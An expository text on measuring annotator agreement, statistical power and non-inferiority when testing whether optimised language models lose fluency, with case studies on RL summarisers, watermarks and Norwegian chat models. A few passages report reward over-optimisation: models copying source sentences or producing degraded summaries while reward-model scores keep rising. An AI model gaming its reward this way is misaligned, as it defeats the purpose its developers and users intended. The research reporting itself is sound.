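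Now suppose the team had tossed a coin for each item to decide which text went on the left, and had shown both annotators the same order. If the team recorded the same votes as "left" and "right" instead of by model, the annotators would still agree on 82 items, but each side would receive about half the votes. Expected agreement would fall to 0.5 and kappa would rise to $(0.82-0.5)/0.5=0.64$.

Both kappa values are correct. When votes are labelled by model, kappa measures whether the annotators agree on which items are exceptions to the base model's usual win, and these two annotators hardly ever do. When votes are labelled by side, it measures whether they choose the same text as more fluent, which they do on 82 of 100 items. The design effect requires the kappa for votes labelled by model, but the kappa for votes labelled by side is more useful for showing that readers can recognise the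 more fluent text.

Labelling by side works only if all the annotators of an item see its texts in the same order. If the order is randomised separately for each annotator, two people who prefer the same text will choose the same side only half the time, and kappa will be about zero however well they agree.

Other coefficients make different assumptions about chance. An early one, $S$, assumes that every answer is equally likely, so it gives 0.64 for these 100 items under either labelling. James says that Gwet's AC1, a more recent one, is more stable when one answer is much more common than the others. It gives 0.78 when the votes are labelled by model. A paper should therefore name its coefficient, say how it labelled the answers, and report raw agreement.

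In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, annotators rated their system significantly more fluent than GPT-2, but Fleiss' kappa for fluency was only 0.245, compared with 0.429 for how reasonable the explanations were. Ji and colleagues attribute the low agreement to GPT-2's own fluency, which left annotators with differing preferences. The significant result is compatible with the low kappa because annotators can disagree about many items and still favour one system overall.

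The annotators may not have agreed less about fluency than about reasonableness. Ties made up 70% of the fluency comparisons with GPT-2, which raises the agreement expected by chance. If the kappas refer to those comparisons and the published percentages are shares of votes, the annotators' answers matched about 65% of the time for fluency and 62% for reasonableness. If the kappas instead pool the comparisons with all four rival systems, the figures are about 62% and 74%. Ji and colleagues don't report raw agreement, so readers can't tell which is right.

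### One annotator or the average of many

When annotators give scores instead of choosing, researchers can measure reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts. Let $\sigma_T^2$ be the variance between texts, $\sigma_A^2$ the variance between annotators in strictness, and $\sigma_E^2$ the remaining variance. For the score of a single annotator,

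$$\mathrm{ICC}_1=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

For the average of $k$ annotators, the last two terms shrink by a factor of $k$:

$$\mathrm{ICC}_k=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2)/k}=\frac{k\,\mathrm{ICC}_1}{1+(k-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}_1}.$$

James lists further versions, including one that ignores differences in annotators' strictness, for researchers who care only whether annotators put the texts in a consistent order.

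In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) used the ICC to find out how many people a study of preferences needs. They took 100 conversations with chatbots, each with two possible responses. One group of participants read the responses and another heard them in a computer voice. Participants rated the quality of each response on a slider from 1 to 100, then said which of the two they preferred. After exclusions, 94 participants remained, and each response had eight to ten ratings.

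| | One rater | Average of about nine raters |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Audio | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The differences between text and audio could easily be due to chance. By a common convention, reliability is moderate above 0.5 and good above 0.75. Reliability was therefore poor for a single rater in both groups and moderate for three or four raters. With about nine raters, it was good for audio and nearly good for text. According to the formula, text ratings would have to be averaged over about 13 people to reach a reliability of 0.80.

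The same formula applies to votes. In the invented study, a kappa of 0.34 means that the average of five votes on an item has a reliability of about 0.72, which is the correlation we should expect between these averages and those of five new annotators judging the same items. This is enough to give a reasonable idea of which texts optimisation has damaged. A team that wants only the overall win rate doesn't need reliable results for single items.

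Reliability also depends on how much the texts differ. Broukhim and colleagues recalculated the ICC of a single text rater on two smaller sets of 30 conversations, using ratings from the same study. It fell from 0.24 to 0.15 on one set and 0.09 on the other. Small samples make these estimates unstable, but the drop also follows from the formula, since $\sigma_T^2$ is smaller when the texts are more alike. If nearly every text in a fluency study reads well, the ICC will be low even if the annotators are careful.

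Reliable ratings don't guarantee reliable choices, either. On one of these smaller sets, Broukhim and colleagues repeatedly split the panel of text raters into two random halves, and both halves gave the higher average to the same response only 54% of the time. Ratings can have a high ICC because the responses to some prompts are much better than the responses to others, even if the two responses to the same prompt are too close for raters to separate. The averaged text ratings on this set had an ICC of only 0.45, and each half had only four or five raters, so the 54% is a low estimate for a full panel. Still, a team collecting pairwise votes shouldn't use an ICC for ratings to decide how many annotators it needs.

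Most studies of preference data report only how often two people agree. Broukhim and colleagues cite rates of 73–77% for summaries, 63% for helpful and harmless chatbot answers, and 60% for music, and warn that such percentages aren't directly comparable. If ties weren't allowed and annotators picked each side equally often, these rates would correspond to kappas of about 0.5, 0.26 and 0.20. Agreement rates also understate how consistent individual annotators are. If each annotator picks the more popular answer with the same probability on every item, an agreement rate of 63% implies a probability of about 75%, because two annotators disagree whenever just one of them picks the less popular answer.

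### Why annotators disagree

Annotators may disagree about fluency because some are careless, because the question is unclear, because the texts are almost equally fluent, or because people have different tastes in prose. All of these lower kappa, so researchers need other data to tell them apart.

| Cause | Data to collect | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Pairs with planted errors, time spent on each item | Missed errors, very fast answers, the same answer to nearly every item |
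| Unclear question | Written reasons, a trial of another wording | Reasons that mention accuracy or length; higher agreement with the new wording |
| Nearly equal fluency | An "equal" option, strength of preference | Many ties and weak preferences from people who catch the planted errors |
| Differences of taste | Annotator numbers, pairs that return on another day | People who repeat their own choices but differ from one another |

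Broukhim and colleagues traced one very low ICC to participants who barely distinguished between responses. In a follow-up, 22 people heard a single voice read both sides of the earlier conversation before they rated the responses. The single-rater ICC was only 0.03. Ten of the 22 used so little of the scale that their ratings had a standard deviation below 10 points, compared with 2 of 23 people in a similar group that heard two voices. The researchers also split the participants by speed and detected no differences between the responses in the faster half's ratings. This analysis was post hoc, and it can't show whether the single voice bored people or the group was just unusual. But the participants hadn't formed the strong, conflicting opinions that a low ICC might suggest.

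Dsouza and Kovatchev used their annotators' ratings and comparisons to find out whether the task or the items caused disagreement. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. The items that caused large disagreements in one task were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean the same items. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. This is plausible, but each item had only two annotators, so an item that is equally ambiguous in both tasks can easily produce disagreement in one and agreement in the other by chance.

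When the researchers converted each person's ratings into a preference, it matched that person's direct choice on 60% of pairs. Two different people making direct choices agreed on 59%. By weighted kappa, people were somewhat more consistent with themselves (0.50) than with each other (0.40). Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from people without a stable preference, although rating and choosing may also have led them to value different things.

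People also agree less when there is less difference to notice. Broukhim and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rate the same responses. When its ratings of two text responses were at least 23 points apart, one person's rating identified the panel's favourite 78% of the time, compared with 49% when they were within 3 points. GPT-4o may have missed differences that people cared about, but the gap between its ratings still predicted where people would agree.

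Differences of taste can push kappa below zero. In the earlier example, five annotators divide 3–2 on every item because each always prefers the same model's style. Raw agreement is 0.4, expected agreement is 0.52 and kappa is −0.25, the lowest value possible with five annotators. Yet each annotator would make the same choices if shown the pairs again on another day. Repeating some pairs is therefore one of the most useful checks on a low kappa. Annotators aren't guessing if they match their own earlier choices 95% of the time, even if they match each other only 60% of the time.

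Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, asks researchers to release every annotator's labels, with annotator numbers and the time spent on each item where possible. She also describes projects in which annotators marked items they were unsure about and explained their answers in writing. Most of this is easy to record during a fluency study but impossible to recover afterwards.

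### Whether low agreement discredits a study

Under Krippendorff's scale, the strictest in common use, researchers should discard data with an agreement coefficient below 0.67 and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.67 and 0.8. Landis and Koch call agreement between 0.2 and 0.4 "fair". The invented study's coefficient of 0.34 is therefore fair on their scale but low enough to discard on Krippendorff's. In the study by Song and colleagues, professional translators choosing between translations reached only 0.24.

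Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, examined 135 papers with human evaluations of generated text and found that only 24 reported agreement. Most of the reported values fell below Krippendorff's threshold, with an average of 0.53 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.62 for alpha. They argue that such thresholds suit tasks with a correct answer, such as marking the verbs in a sentence, and that two people can hold different but equally valid opinions about fluency. In their own trial, they repeatedly discussed and revised the guidelines, but some disagreement always remained. In *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018), they had warned that trying too hard to remove disagreement could reward text that is less like human language.

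Plank reserves "error" for slips such as lapses of attention. She calls other differences between annotators' labels "human label variation", because "disagreement" suggests that at most one of the answers can be right. *We need to consider disagreement in evaluation* points out that annotators disagree even on tasks that seem objective. On this view, a 3–2 vote about two sentences shows a real difference among readers, which a majority label hides.

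However, researchers who accept this too readily may excuse a badly designed study. *RankME* (2018) notes that earlier work tended to blame inconsistent ratings on individual preferences. Its own design, which combines a continuous scale with comparisons between texts, made ratings significantly more consistent than traditional methods did. Amidei and colleagues still say that without a reliability study there are no solid reasons to accept an evaluation's conclusions.

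They recommend reporting correlation alongside agreement. If one judge gives three texts 2, 3 and 4 out of 5 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the judges never agree but their scores are perfectly correlated. Reporting correlation helps with ratings, but much less with pairwise votes, because choosing between two texts already removes differences in strictness. When two annotators use each answer equally often, the correlation between their votes is the same as Cohen's kappa.

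James stresses that high agreement shows that annotators are consistent, not that they are measuring the intended quality, and that oversimplified guidelines can produce it. If annotators learn in training that concise writing is fluent, they might all choose the shorter text and reach a kappa near 1 without judging fluency. James also cites evidence that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which may raise agreement.

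A low kappa matters more when a study claims that fluency didn't change than when it reports a significant difference. Random guesses pull the win rate towards 50%. If 40% of votes are guesses and attentive annotators prefer the base model 60% of the time, the observed rate falls to 56%. Guessing can therefore hide a loss of fluency, but it can't create a consistent preference for one model, apart from the false positives that any test allows. A significant difference can be convincing despite a low kappa, provided that the analysis allows for clustered votes. The difference may still reflect something other than fluency, such as length, but a high kappa wouldn't rule that out either.

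A claim that optimisation did no harm is more vulnerable, because inattentive annotators would also produce a win rate near 50%. They would lower kappa too. When votes divide about evenly, random guessing on 40% of them multiplies the preference margin by 0.6 but kappa by about $0.6^2$, so a kappa of 0.34 would fall to 0.12. Attentive annotators could also produce a kappa that low if the two models were equally fluent, so the study needs separate evidence that its annotators would have noticed a loss of fluency. Pairs with planted errors can provide it, if the errors are as subtle as the damage the team wants to rule out. If annotators choose the intact text in 95% of these pairs, the low kappa on the real pairs is more likely to come from similar texts or differing tastes than from carelessness. If they choose it in only 60%, even a win rate of exactly 50% is poor evidence that the writing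 is as good as before.

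## How many comparisons are needed, and how to show that fluency was not lost

Even careful annotators can't show that optimisation preserved fluency if they judge too few texts, because a small study will often find no significant difference even when there is one. Researchers have long mistaken such results for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was not significant.

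Testing only for a loss can't show that fluency was preserved. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided test for models that engineers have altered to make them cheaper to run. It is in effect a binomial test on the questions that only one of the two models, the original or the altered one, answers correctly. A significant result is evidence that the model got worse, but a non-significant result is not evidence that it stayed as good.

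### Detecting a loss

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. Suppose the base model's true win rate is $\tfrac12+\delta$. With $n$ independent comparisons and no ties, the standard error of the observed win rate is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors above one half. For this to happen in 90% of studies, the true rate has to be a further 1.28 standard errors above that threshold, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 1.28 standard errors below its true value only 10% of the time. So

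$$\delta=\frac{1.96+1.28}{2\sqrt n},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n\approx\frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{4\delta^2}\approx\frac{2.63}{\delta^2}.$$

For other significance levels and powers, 1.96 and 1.28 are replaced by the corresponding values of the normal distribution. At 80% power, for example, 1.28 becomes 0.84 and the constant falls to 1.96. Halving the preference margin quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

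| Base model's true win rate | Comparisons for 90% power | Chance that 100 comparisons show a significant loss |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 6,567 | 4% |
| 55% | 1,051 | 13% |
| 60% | 263 | 46% |
| 65% | 117 | 83% |
| 70% | 66 | 98% |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own medical answers, gives almost the same figure, about 114 observations, for a 65% win rate.

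Solving the formula for δ gives the smallest departure from a 50–50 split that a study of a given size can reliably detect. With 100 comparisons, δ is 0.16, so the study reliably detects only preferences of about 66–34 or stronger. If readers prefer the base model 60–40, the study will miss the loss of fluency more often than not.

Small studies also exaggerate the losses they do find. With 100 comparisons, a significant result requires at least 61 wins. If the true win rate is 55%, every study that detects the loss will therefore report a win rate at least 11 points above 50%, instead of 5.

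The formula counts only comparisons with a winner. If annotators answer "equal" 44% of the time, as in the earlier example, it takes about 470 judgements to get 263 with a winner. If several votes share an item or an annotator, the design effect raises the required number further.

### How large studies have been

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons of human rating scores from 41 papers at a leading language-technology conference in 2019. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and 57% of the experiments collected three ratings per item. The researchers then simulated such studies, using the variation between texts and between raters in several large datasets. With the variation typical of most of those datasets, 100 items and three raters were too few to reliably detect a difference between systems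 smaller than a fifth of the rating scale. The simulated figures don't carry over directly to pairwise votes because they are based on ratings. More judgements are also needed today than in 2019 because, as *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) points out, the texts of better models differ less often and more subtly.

In a January 2026 preprint, Lee applied the sample-size formula to votes from Chatbot Arena. He found 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, not counting ties. In the median pair, the stronger model won 82% of the votes, a difference that 26 votes would usually detect. But six pairs, or 17.6%, were within 10 points of even, and a study would need 506 votes to detect their median margin of 7.2 points. Lee notes that comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, so close pairs may be more common among those he left out. Two versions of the same model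 are also likely to be closer than two unrelated models, so a fluency study should plan for a margin like those of the six close pairs.

Lee also analysed MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena type their own. The median margin was 28.5 points in MT-Bench and 32.1 in Chatbot Arena, which doesn't support his conclusion that MT-Bench's curated prompts produce larger margins. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs were within 10 points of even, and they would typically need 1,878 votes. When he drew equal numbers of votes from both sources, differences were easier to detect in MT-Bench, but this analysis appears to include many more Arena pairs than the original 34.

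He attributes the advantage to variation between prompts, which is about 1.5 times as large in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench. But Arena prompts almost never repeat, so a model's win rate on one usually rests on a single vote and is either 0 or 100%. The variation between Arena prompts therefore includes all the randomness of single votes, which MT-Bench partly averages out by collecting several votes per question. This means a team can't count on curated prompts to reduce the sample it needs.

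Lee also advises estimating δ from a pilot study of 30 to 100 votes. In his example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies a full study of 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from roughly 41% to 70%. At the top of the interval, 66 votes would be enough, while at 50% there would be no difference to detect. A pilot is useful for finding out how often annotators declare a tie or misread the question, but a team should instead base the sample size on the smallest loss of fluency it would be unwilling to miss.

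### Testing for no important loss

To claim that optimisation preserved fluency, a team has to reverse the hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes that there was an important loss, and the data have to reject it. Suppose the team decides in advance that a true win rate of 55% or more for the base model would be an important loss. The non-inferiority margin is then 5 points, and the claim succeeds if

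$$\hat p+1.645\times\mathrm{SE}<0.55,$$

where $\hat p$ is the base model's observed win rate. The left-hand side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. If the true rate were 55% or higher, this upper bound would fall below 55% in at most about 5% of studies.

The invented study, with five votes on each of 100 items, fails this test. The base model's win rate was 55% with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so the upper bound is about 61%. The study would have supported the claim only if the base model had won at most 49.4% of the votes, which would have put the optimised model slightly ahead. Yet the ordinary test on the same data gave a p-value of 0.14, which many researchers would have reported as no loss of fluency.

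If the two models are equally fluent, the number of independent comparisons needed for 90% power is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+1.28)^2}{4\times0.05^2}\approx857.$$

With 100 comparisons, the team could claim that fluency was not lost if the base model won 46 or fewer, which happens in about 24% of studies of equally fluent models. The number of comparisons needed rises quickly if there was a small loss, because the base model's true win rate is then closer to the 55% margin. If that rate is 52%, the team needs about 2,380 comparisons to show that it is below 55%. A team that expects a slight loss should base its sample size on that loss rather than assume the models are equally fluent.

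Some researchers use a stricter test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends checking the end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval. This replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and raises the number of comparisons needed from 857 to about 1,050.

A large sample doesn't protect against careless annotators. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* gives two reasons why failing to find a difference doesn't establish non-inferiority. The sample may be too small, or the study may be unable to detect real differences, which medical statisticians call a lack of assay sensitivity. The second problem affects non-inferiority tests too. If attentive readers prefer the base model 58% of the time but 40% of the votes are guesses, the base model's expected win rate is 54.8%. With enough votes, the team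 would establish that this rate is below 55%, even though attentive readers prefer the base model more often than that. The pairs with planted errors therefore matter as much as the sample size.

### Choosing the margin

The original model would have a 55% win rate if the optimised model's text were plainly worse on one prompt in ten and indistinguishable on the other nine, since $0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$. Many developers would consider that important, even though 55% may sound harmless. Limiting the plainly worse texts to one in 25 would require a margin of 2 percentage points and about 5,350 comparisons.

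Drug regulators set the margin more systematically. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes the fixed-margin approach in the US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance. Researchers estimate from earlier trials how much better the standard drug is than a placebo, and take the lower end of the 95% interval as a cautious estimate of its benefit. They then set the margin so that the new drug keeps typically at least half of this benefit.

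A fluency study could use the base model's predecessor in place of the placebo. Suppose earlier annotators preferred the base model to its predecessor 62% of the time, with an interval starting at 58%. The cautious estimate of the improvement is then 8 points above an even split, and requiring the optimised model to keep at least half of it gives a margin of 4 points. The earlier comparison needs to have used similar prompts, annotators and instructions, because changing any of them can affect the win rate.

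The team can also give the margin a concrete meaning by inserting one grammatical slip per 300 words into otherwise good texts and measuring how often readers prefer the originals. If readers prefer the originals 54% of the time, a margin of 4 points allows a loss of fluency about as noticeable as those slips.

Neither method removes the need for judgement. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* observes that the difference that matters may vary from one patient or clinician to another. A publisher might reject a loss of fluency that users of a coding assistant would never notice. The team therefore has to state its margin, and the reasons for it, before seeing the votes. A reviewer of *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use software tools, suggested a margin of 7 points after the results were in. The researchers reported the analysis but labelled it exploratory, and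 stated that nobody had independently established 7 points as negligible.

Researchers can also report the tightest margin that their data support, as in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests how well language models can report on their own computation. For the invented study, that margin is $0.55-0.5+1.645\times0.034$, or about 10.6 points. Readers who would tolerate a loss that large can accept the claim, and others can reject it. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but researchers still have to commit to a margin to call the result a success.

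A margin that is acceptable for one update may allow too large a loss over several. Suppose a developer releases five successive updates, and readers prefer the previous version to each new one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common statistical model of comparisons, the odds multiply, so readers would prefer the original to the fifth update about 73% of the time. A developer who optimises in many small steps should also compare the latest version with the original.

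### A Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the loss is unimportant, which a non-inferiority test doesn't. It requires a prior, which specifies how plausible each win rate was before the study. If every value was equally plausible, the results of the invented study give a distribution for the base model's true win rate centred on 55%, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. The probability that the true win rate is below 55% is then about 50%, far short of the 95% that a team might require. The probability that readers prefer the base model at all is about 93%.

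The prior can affect the conclusion. Suppose similar optimisations have usually done little harm, so the team starts with a prior centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The probability that the loss is unimportant then rises from 50% to about 71%. This is reasonable if the earlier evidence is good, but a team could make almost any small study look reassuring by choosing a strong enough prior that optimisation is harmless. The registered plan should therefore fix the prior as well as the margin, and the report should also show the result under a less favourable prior.

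### More items or more annotators

A team with money for a fixed number of votes can spread them over many items or collect several on each. The next table shows how many votes the team needs to establish a 5-point margin with 90% power when the models are equally fluent. It assumes that votes on the same item have a correlation of 0.34, as in the invented study, and ignores differences between annotators.

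| Votes per item | Items | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 857 | 857 |
| 3 | 480 | 1,440 |
| 5 | 405 | 2,025 |
| 10 | 348 | 3,480 |

Collecting five votes per item more than halves the number of items but more than doubles the number of votes. Which is cheaper depends on the cost of an item, $c_I$, compared with the cost of a vote, $c_V$. If ρ is the correlation between votes on the same item, the number of votes per item that minimises the total cost is

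$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_I}{c_V}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If an item costs as much to prepare as a vote, $m$ is 1.4 here, and if it costs four times as much, $m$ is 2.8. Generating texts with a language model costs almost nothing, so one vote per item is usually best. Several votes per item make sense when suitable prompts are scarce or an expert has to write each one.

Published evidence mostly favours rating more documents over collecting more ratings per document. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), more items helped most when the measure was a count of wins, while more ratings per item helped most when it was the distance between each model's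 output and human judgements. The second result is expected, because measuring the distance from people's typical answer requires knowing that answer for each item.

Card and colleagues, by contrast, recommend larger samples, particularly through more workers per item. But in their simulations, adding workers to a study of a given size adds both votes and people. More people help even if each item gets only one vote. Suppose annotators differ in their leaning towards one model with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the estimate from the invented study. Power then falls from 90% to about 60% if five people share the 857 comparisons, but only to about 85% if 40 people share them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a similar effect in data on toxicity and conversational safety, where an analysis that tracked raters across items needed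 more raters and a larger budget.

The best design for most fluency studies is therefore one vote on each of many items, from many annotators. Several people should judge each item in a random subset of perhaps 100, since you can't measure agreement between annotators with only one vote per item.

### Two tests of watermarked text

Two large examples of claims that text quality survived a change come from watermarking. A watermark slightly alters how a program picks words from a model's probabilities, so that someone with a secret key can later recognise the text. It is a form of steering that developers want readers not to notice.

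*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Google's SynthID-Text on live users of the Gemini chatbot. Google sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the ordinary one, producing nearly 20 million responses. Users could rate a response thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that any difference in quality and usefulness was negligible, and that the watermark caused no loss of text quality.

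The twenty million figure counts responses, however, and most users of a chatbot don't rate what they read. The article doesn't give the number of ratings or a margin for "negligible". If users rated one response in 1,000, each model would have about 10,000 ratings, and the 95% interval for the difference in thumbs-up rates could extend 1.4 points either side. If they rated one in 100, it would extend about 0.4 points. Either interval might be narrow enough to call the difference negligible, but readers need the actual interval to judge.

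A thumbs-up also measures general satisfaction, so even a narrow interval would not rule out a small loss of fluency. A separate reason to expect little harm is that the researchers designed the watermark to leave each word's probability unchanged on average over the random values that guide the choice, a guarantee that training against a reward lacks.

Dathathri and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison that is closer to a fluency study. Raters compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions on five qualities, one of which combined grammaticality and coherence, and showed no significant preference on any of them. The sample was large enough to support a useful non-inferiority claim. If the judgements were independent, the models equally good and there were no ties, 3,000 comparisons would usually rule out a win rate above about 53% for the ordinary text. If 80% were ties,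 the remaining 600 would usually rule out a win rate above about 56%. The researchers published the ratings, so anyone can run the non-inferiority test.

In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) did test for equivalence when they evaluated another watermark, developed at Meta. An equivalence test must rule out an important difference in either direction. As *Through the looking glass* explains, researchers usually check whether a 90% interval lies entirely within the margin, a method that regulators use to show that a generic drug matches the original. An equivalence test suits a watermark, which should make no noticeable difference, but a team worried only about lost fluency needs to rule out a difference in just that direction.

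The human study covered 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, with three annotators per pair. By majority label, the watermarked text won 643 pairs, the ordinary text won 620, and the other 4,737 were ties. The net difference favoured the watermark by 0.4 points, with a 90% interval from −0.6 to +1.4, well inside the 5-point margin. Four of the five languages also passed when tested separately. Arabic narrowly failed because its interval reached +5.2, so the watermarked text might have been better by more than the margin. The interval's lower end was about −1.2, so Arabic would easily have passed a non-inferiority test.

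The many ties make this margin more generous than it looks. In English, 86.5% of pairs were ties, so a net difference of 5 points would mean that the ordinary text won about 69% of the pairs with a winner. It won 146 of 270, or 54%, with a one-sided upper bound of 59%. English passes with a margin of 5 points across all pairs, but would fail if the upper bound on the ordinary text's win rate, excluding ties, had to be below 55%. The pooled results pass both tests.

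Majority labels can also hide a loss when ties are common. Suppose each annotator independently prefers the ordinary text 15% of the time, prefers the watermarked text 5% of the time, and sees no difference the other 80% of the time. The net difference between individual votes is 10 points. But two of three annotators will seldom notice a difference on the same item, so the net difference between majority labels is only 5.4 points. A team that expects many ties should therefore apply its margin to the average of the individual votes, and also report the win rate excluding ties.

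## What human comparisons of optimised models have found

Readers have judged optimised text to be worse in some studies, better in others and no different in the rest. Some studies asked readers specifically about fluency, while others asked only which text was better. Overall preference is weak evidence about fluency.

### Rewards that count matching words

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a translation model that was trained to predict the words of human translations, then refined with reinforcement learning. The reward was similar to BLEU, the standard automatic score at the time, and measured how many short word sequences a translation shared with a human one. For English to French, the refinement raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. People rated 500 translations on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average was 4.46 before the refinement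 and 4.44 after it.

The baseline was the right one because it was the same system just before reinforcement learning. But the raters judged meaning and grammar together, so a small gain in accuracy could have offset a small loss of fluency. The Google team suggested that the sample was too small, that the gain in BLEU was too slight for people to notice, or that BLEU doesn't match what readers value. The sample may have been more informative than they thought. If the differences between each sentence's two scores had a standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval for the average change would run from about −0.11 to +0.07, which would rule out all but a tiny loss of overall quality.

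A year later, Paulus, Xiong and Socher found a clear loss of readability in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained a model to summarise news articles with ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary, as the reward. For 100 articles, five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 10 on relevance and on readability (how well written it was).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
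|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the words of human summaries | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning alone produced the highest ROUGE score but by far the least readable summaries, which tended to end in short, truncated sentences. When the researchers kept the original word-prediction task alongside the reward, ROUGE still rose and readability didn't fall. Readability here is close to fluency. The 2.58-point drop under reinforcement learning alone, over 500 ratings, is too large to put down to chance, but the apparent 0.28-point gain from combining word prediction with the reward is much less certain.

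### Rewards learned from people's choices

Ziegler and colleagues replaced word matching with a reward model trained on people's choices. Besides the stylistic experiments, they trained models to summarise. Workers rated the summaries highly, but the models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences are as fluent as the source, so a fluency comparison might have found no loss even though the models had almost stopped writing their own sentences.

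*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same approach to Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to summaries written by a person 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

Those percentages describe overall preference. The researchers also had people rate summaries separately for coverage (how much of the post's important content they include), accuracy and coherence. They defined a coherent summary as one that is easy to understand on its own and free of English errors, which is nearly the definition of fluency used here. Training on feedback improved all three ratings, but it improved coverage the most. Most of the overall preference therefore probably came from what the summaries contained rather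 than how they read.

To test the effect of further optimisation, the same team trained a series of models against one reward model, letting each move further from its starting point, and had people compare the summaries with human-written ones. At first, people liked the summaries more as the reward model's predictions rose. Then their preference levelled off and fell while the predictions kept rising. The paper's examples from an over-optimised model are run-on complaints full of slang and misspellings, so the language had clearly broken down by that stage. But the comparisons measured only overall preference, so fluency could have started to fall before preference peaked, as long as the content was still improving.

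### Fluency judged by name: the Norwegian study

All three models in the study by Samuel and colleagues descend from Mistral Nemo, an open model. One is Mistral AI's own chat version of it. The other two start from NorMistral, a version further pretrained on Norwegian text. The researchers trained one copy of NorMistral on conversations machine-translated from English. They trained the other briefly on English conversations and then with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only from its own recent answers. They used the chat version of Mistral Nemo to grade those answers from 1 to 10.

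Five native speakers compared the models' answers to 100 prompts in pairs. The model trained with reinforcement learning had a win rate of 67.5% against the model trained on translations and 91.8% against Mistral Nemo. The model trained on translations had a win rate of 87.5% against Mistral Nemo. Annotators judged the two Norwegian models equal in about a third of their comparisons. Samuel and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to occasional translationese, wording that reads like a literal translation.

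They report percentages, not counts, but these are enough for a sign test. A tie earned half a point, so a score of 67.5 on 100 items means that the model trained with reinforcement learning won 35 more items than it lost, however many were tied. If 33 items were tied, it won 51 and lost 16, which is a 76% win rate without ties, and the p-value is below 0.0001. In the least favourable case, with a single tie, it won 67 and lost 32, and the p-value is still below 0.001. Chance in the choice of prompts is therefore a poor explanation for the result.

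The 91.8% doesn't fit this scoring, because 100 items can only produce multiples of half a percentage point. A few items may be missing from that comparison; 90 points out of 98, for example, would give 91.8%. Missing so few items would not affect the conclusion.

When annotators chose one of the two texts, they matched the consensus 83.2% of the time. Each annotator's vote helps to form the consensus, which inflates this rate. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. If all items were equally difficult and nobody answered "equal", a rate of 83.2% would mean that any two annotators chose the same text about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

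The study's annotation guidelines may have widened the gaps in two ways. They told annotators that an answer even partly in English was less fluent than a Norwegian one, regardless of its quality, so Mistral Nemo may have lost some comparisons for using the wrong language rather than for writing clumsy Norwegian. They also described translationese and gave examples, such as a word-for-word rendering of "make a difference". Translationese does make text less fluent, but annotators who have just read examples of it will notice it more often than ordinary readers do.

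Samuel and colleagues stress that the reward didn't explicitly target fluency. That is mostly true, since the grading instructions focus on correctness, safety, reasoning and length. However, one item under "style" is whether the text is easy to read and understand, and answers in English are heavily penalised. The reward therefore somewhat favoured readable Norwegian.

The five annotators found NorMistral's Norwegian more fluent after it trained on its own answers than after it trained on translations. Their votes can't show whether reinforcement learning made the model more or less fluent than before, because they never saw its text from before either kind of training.

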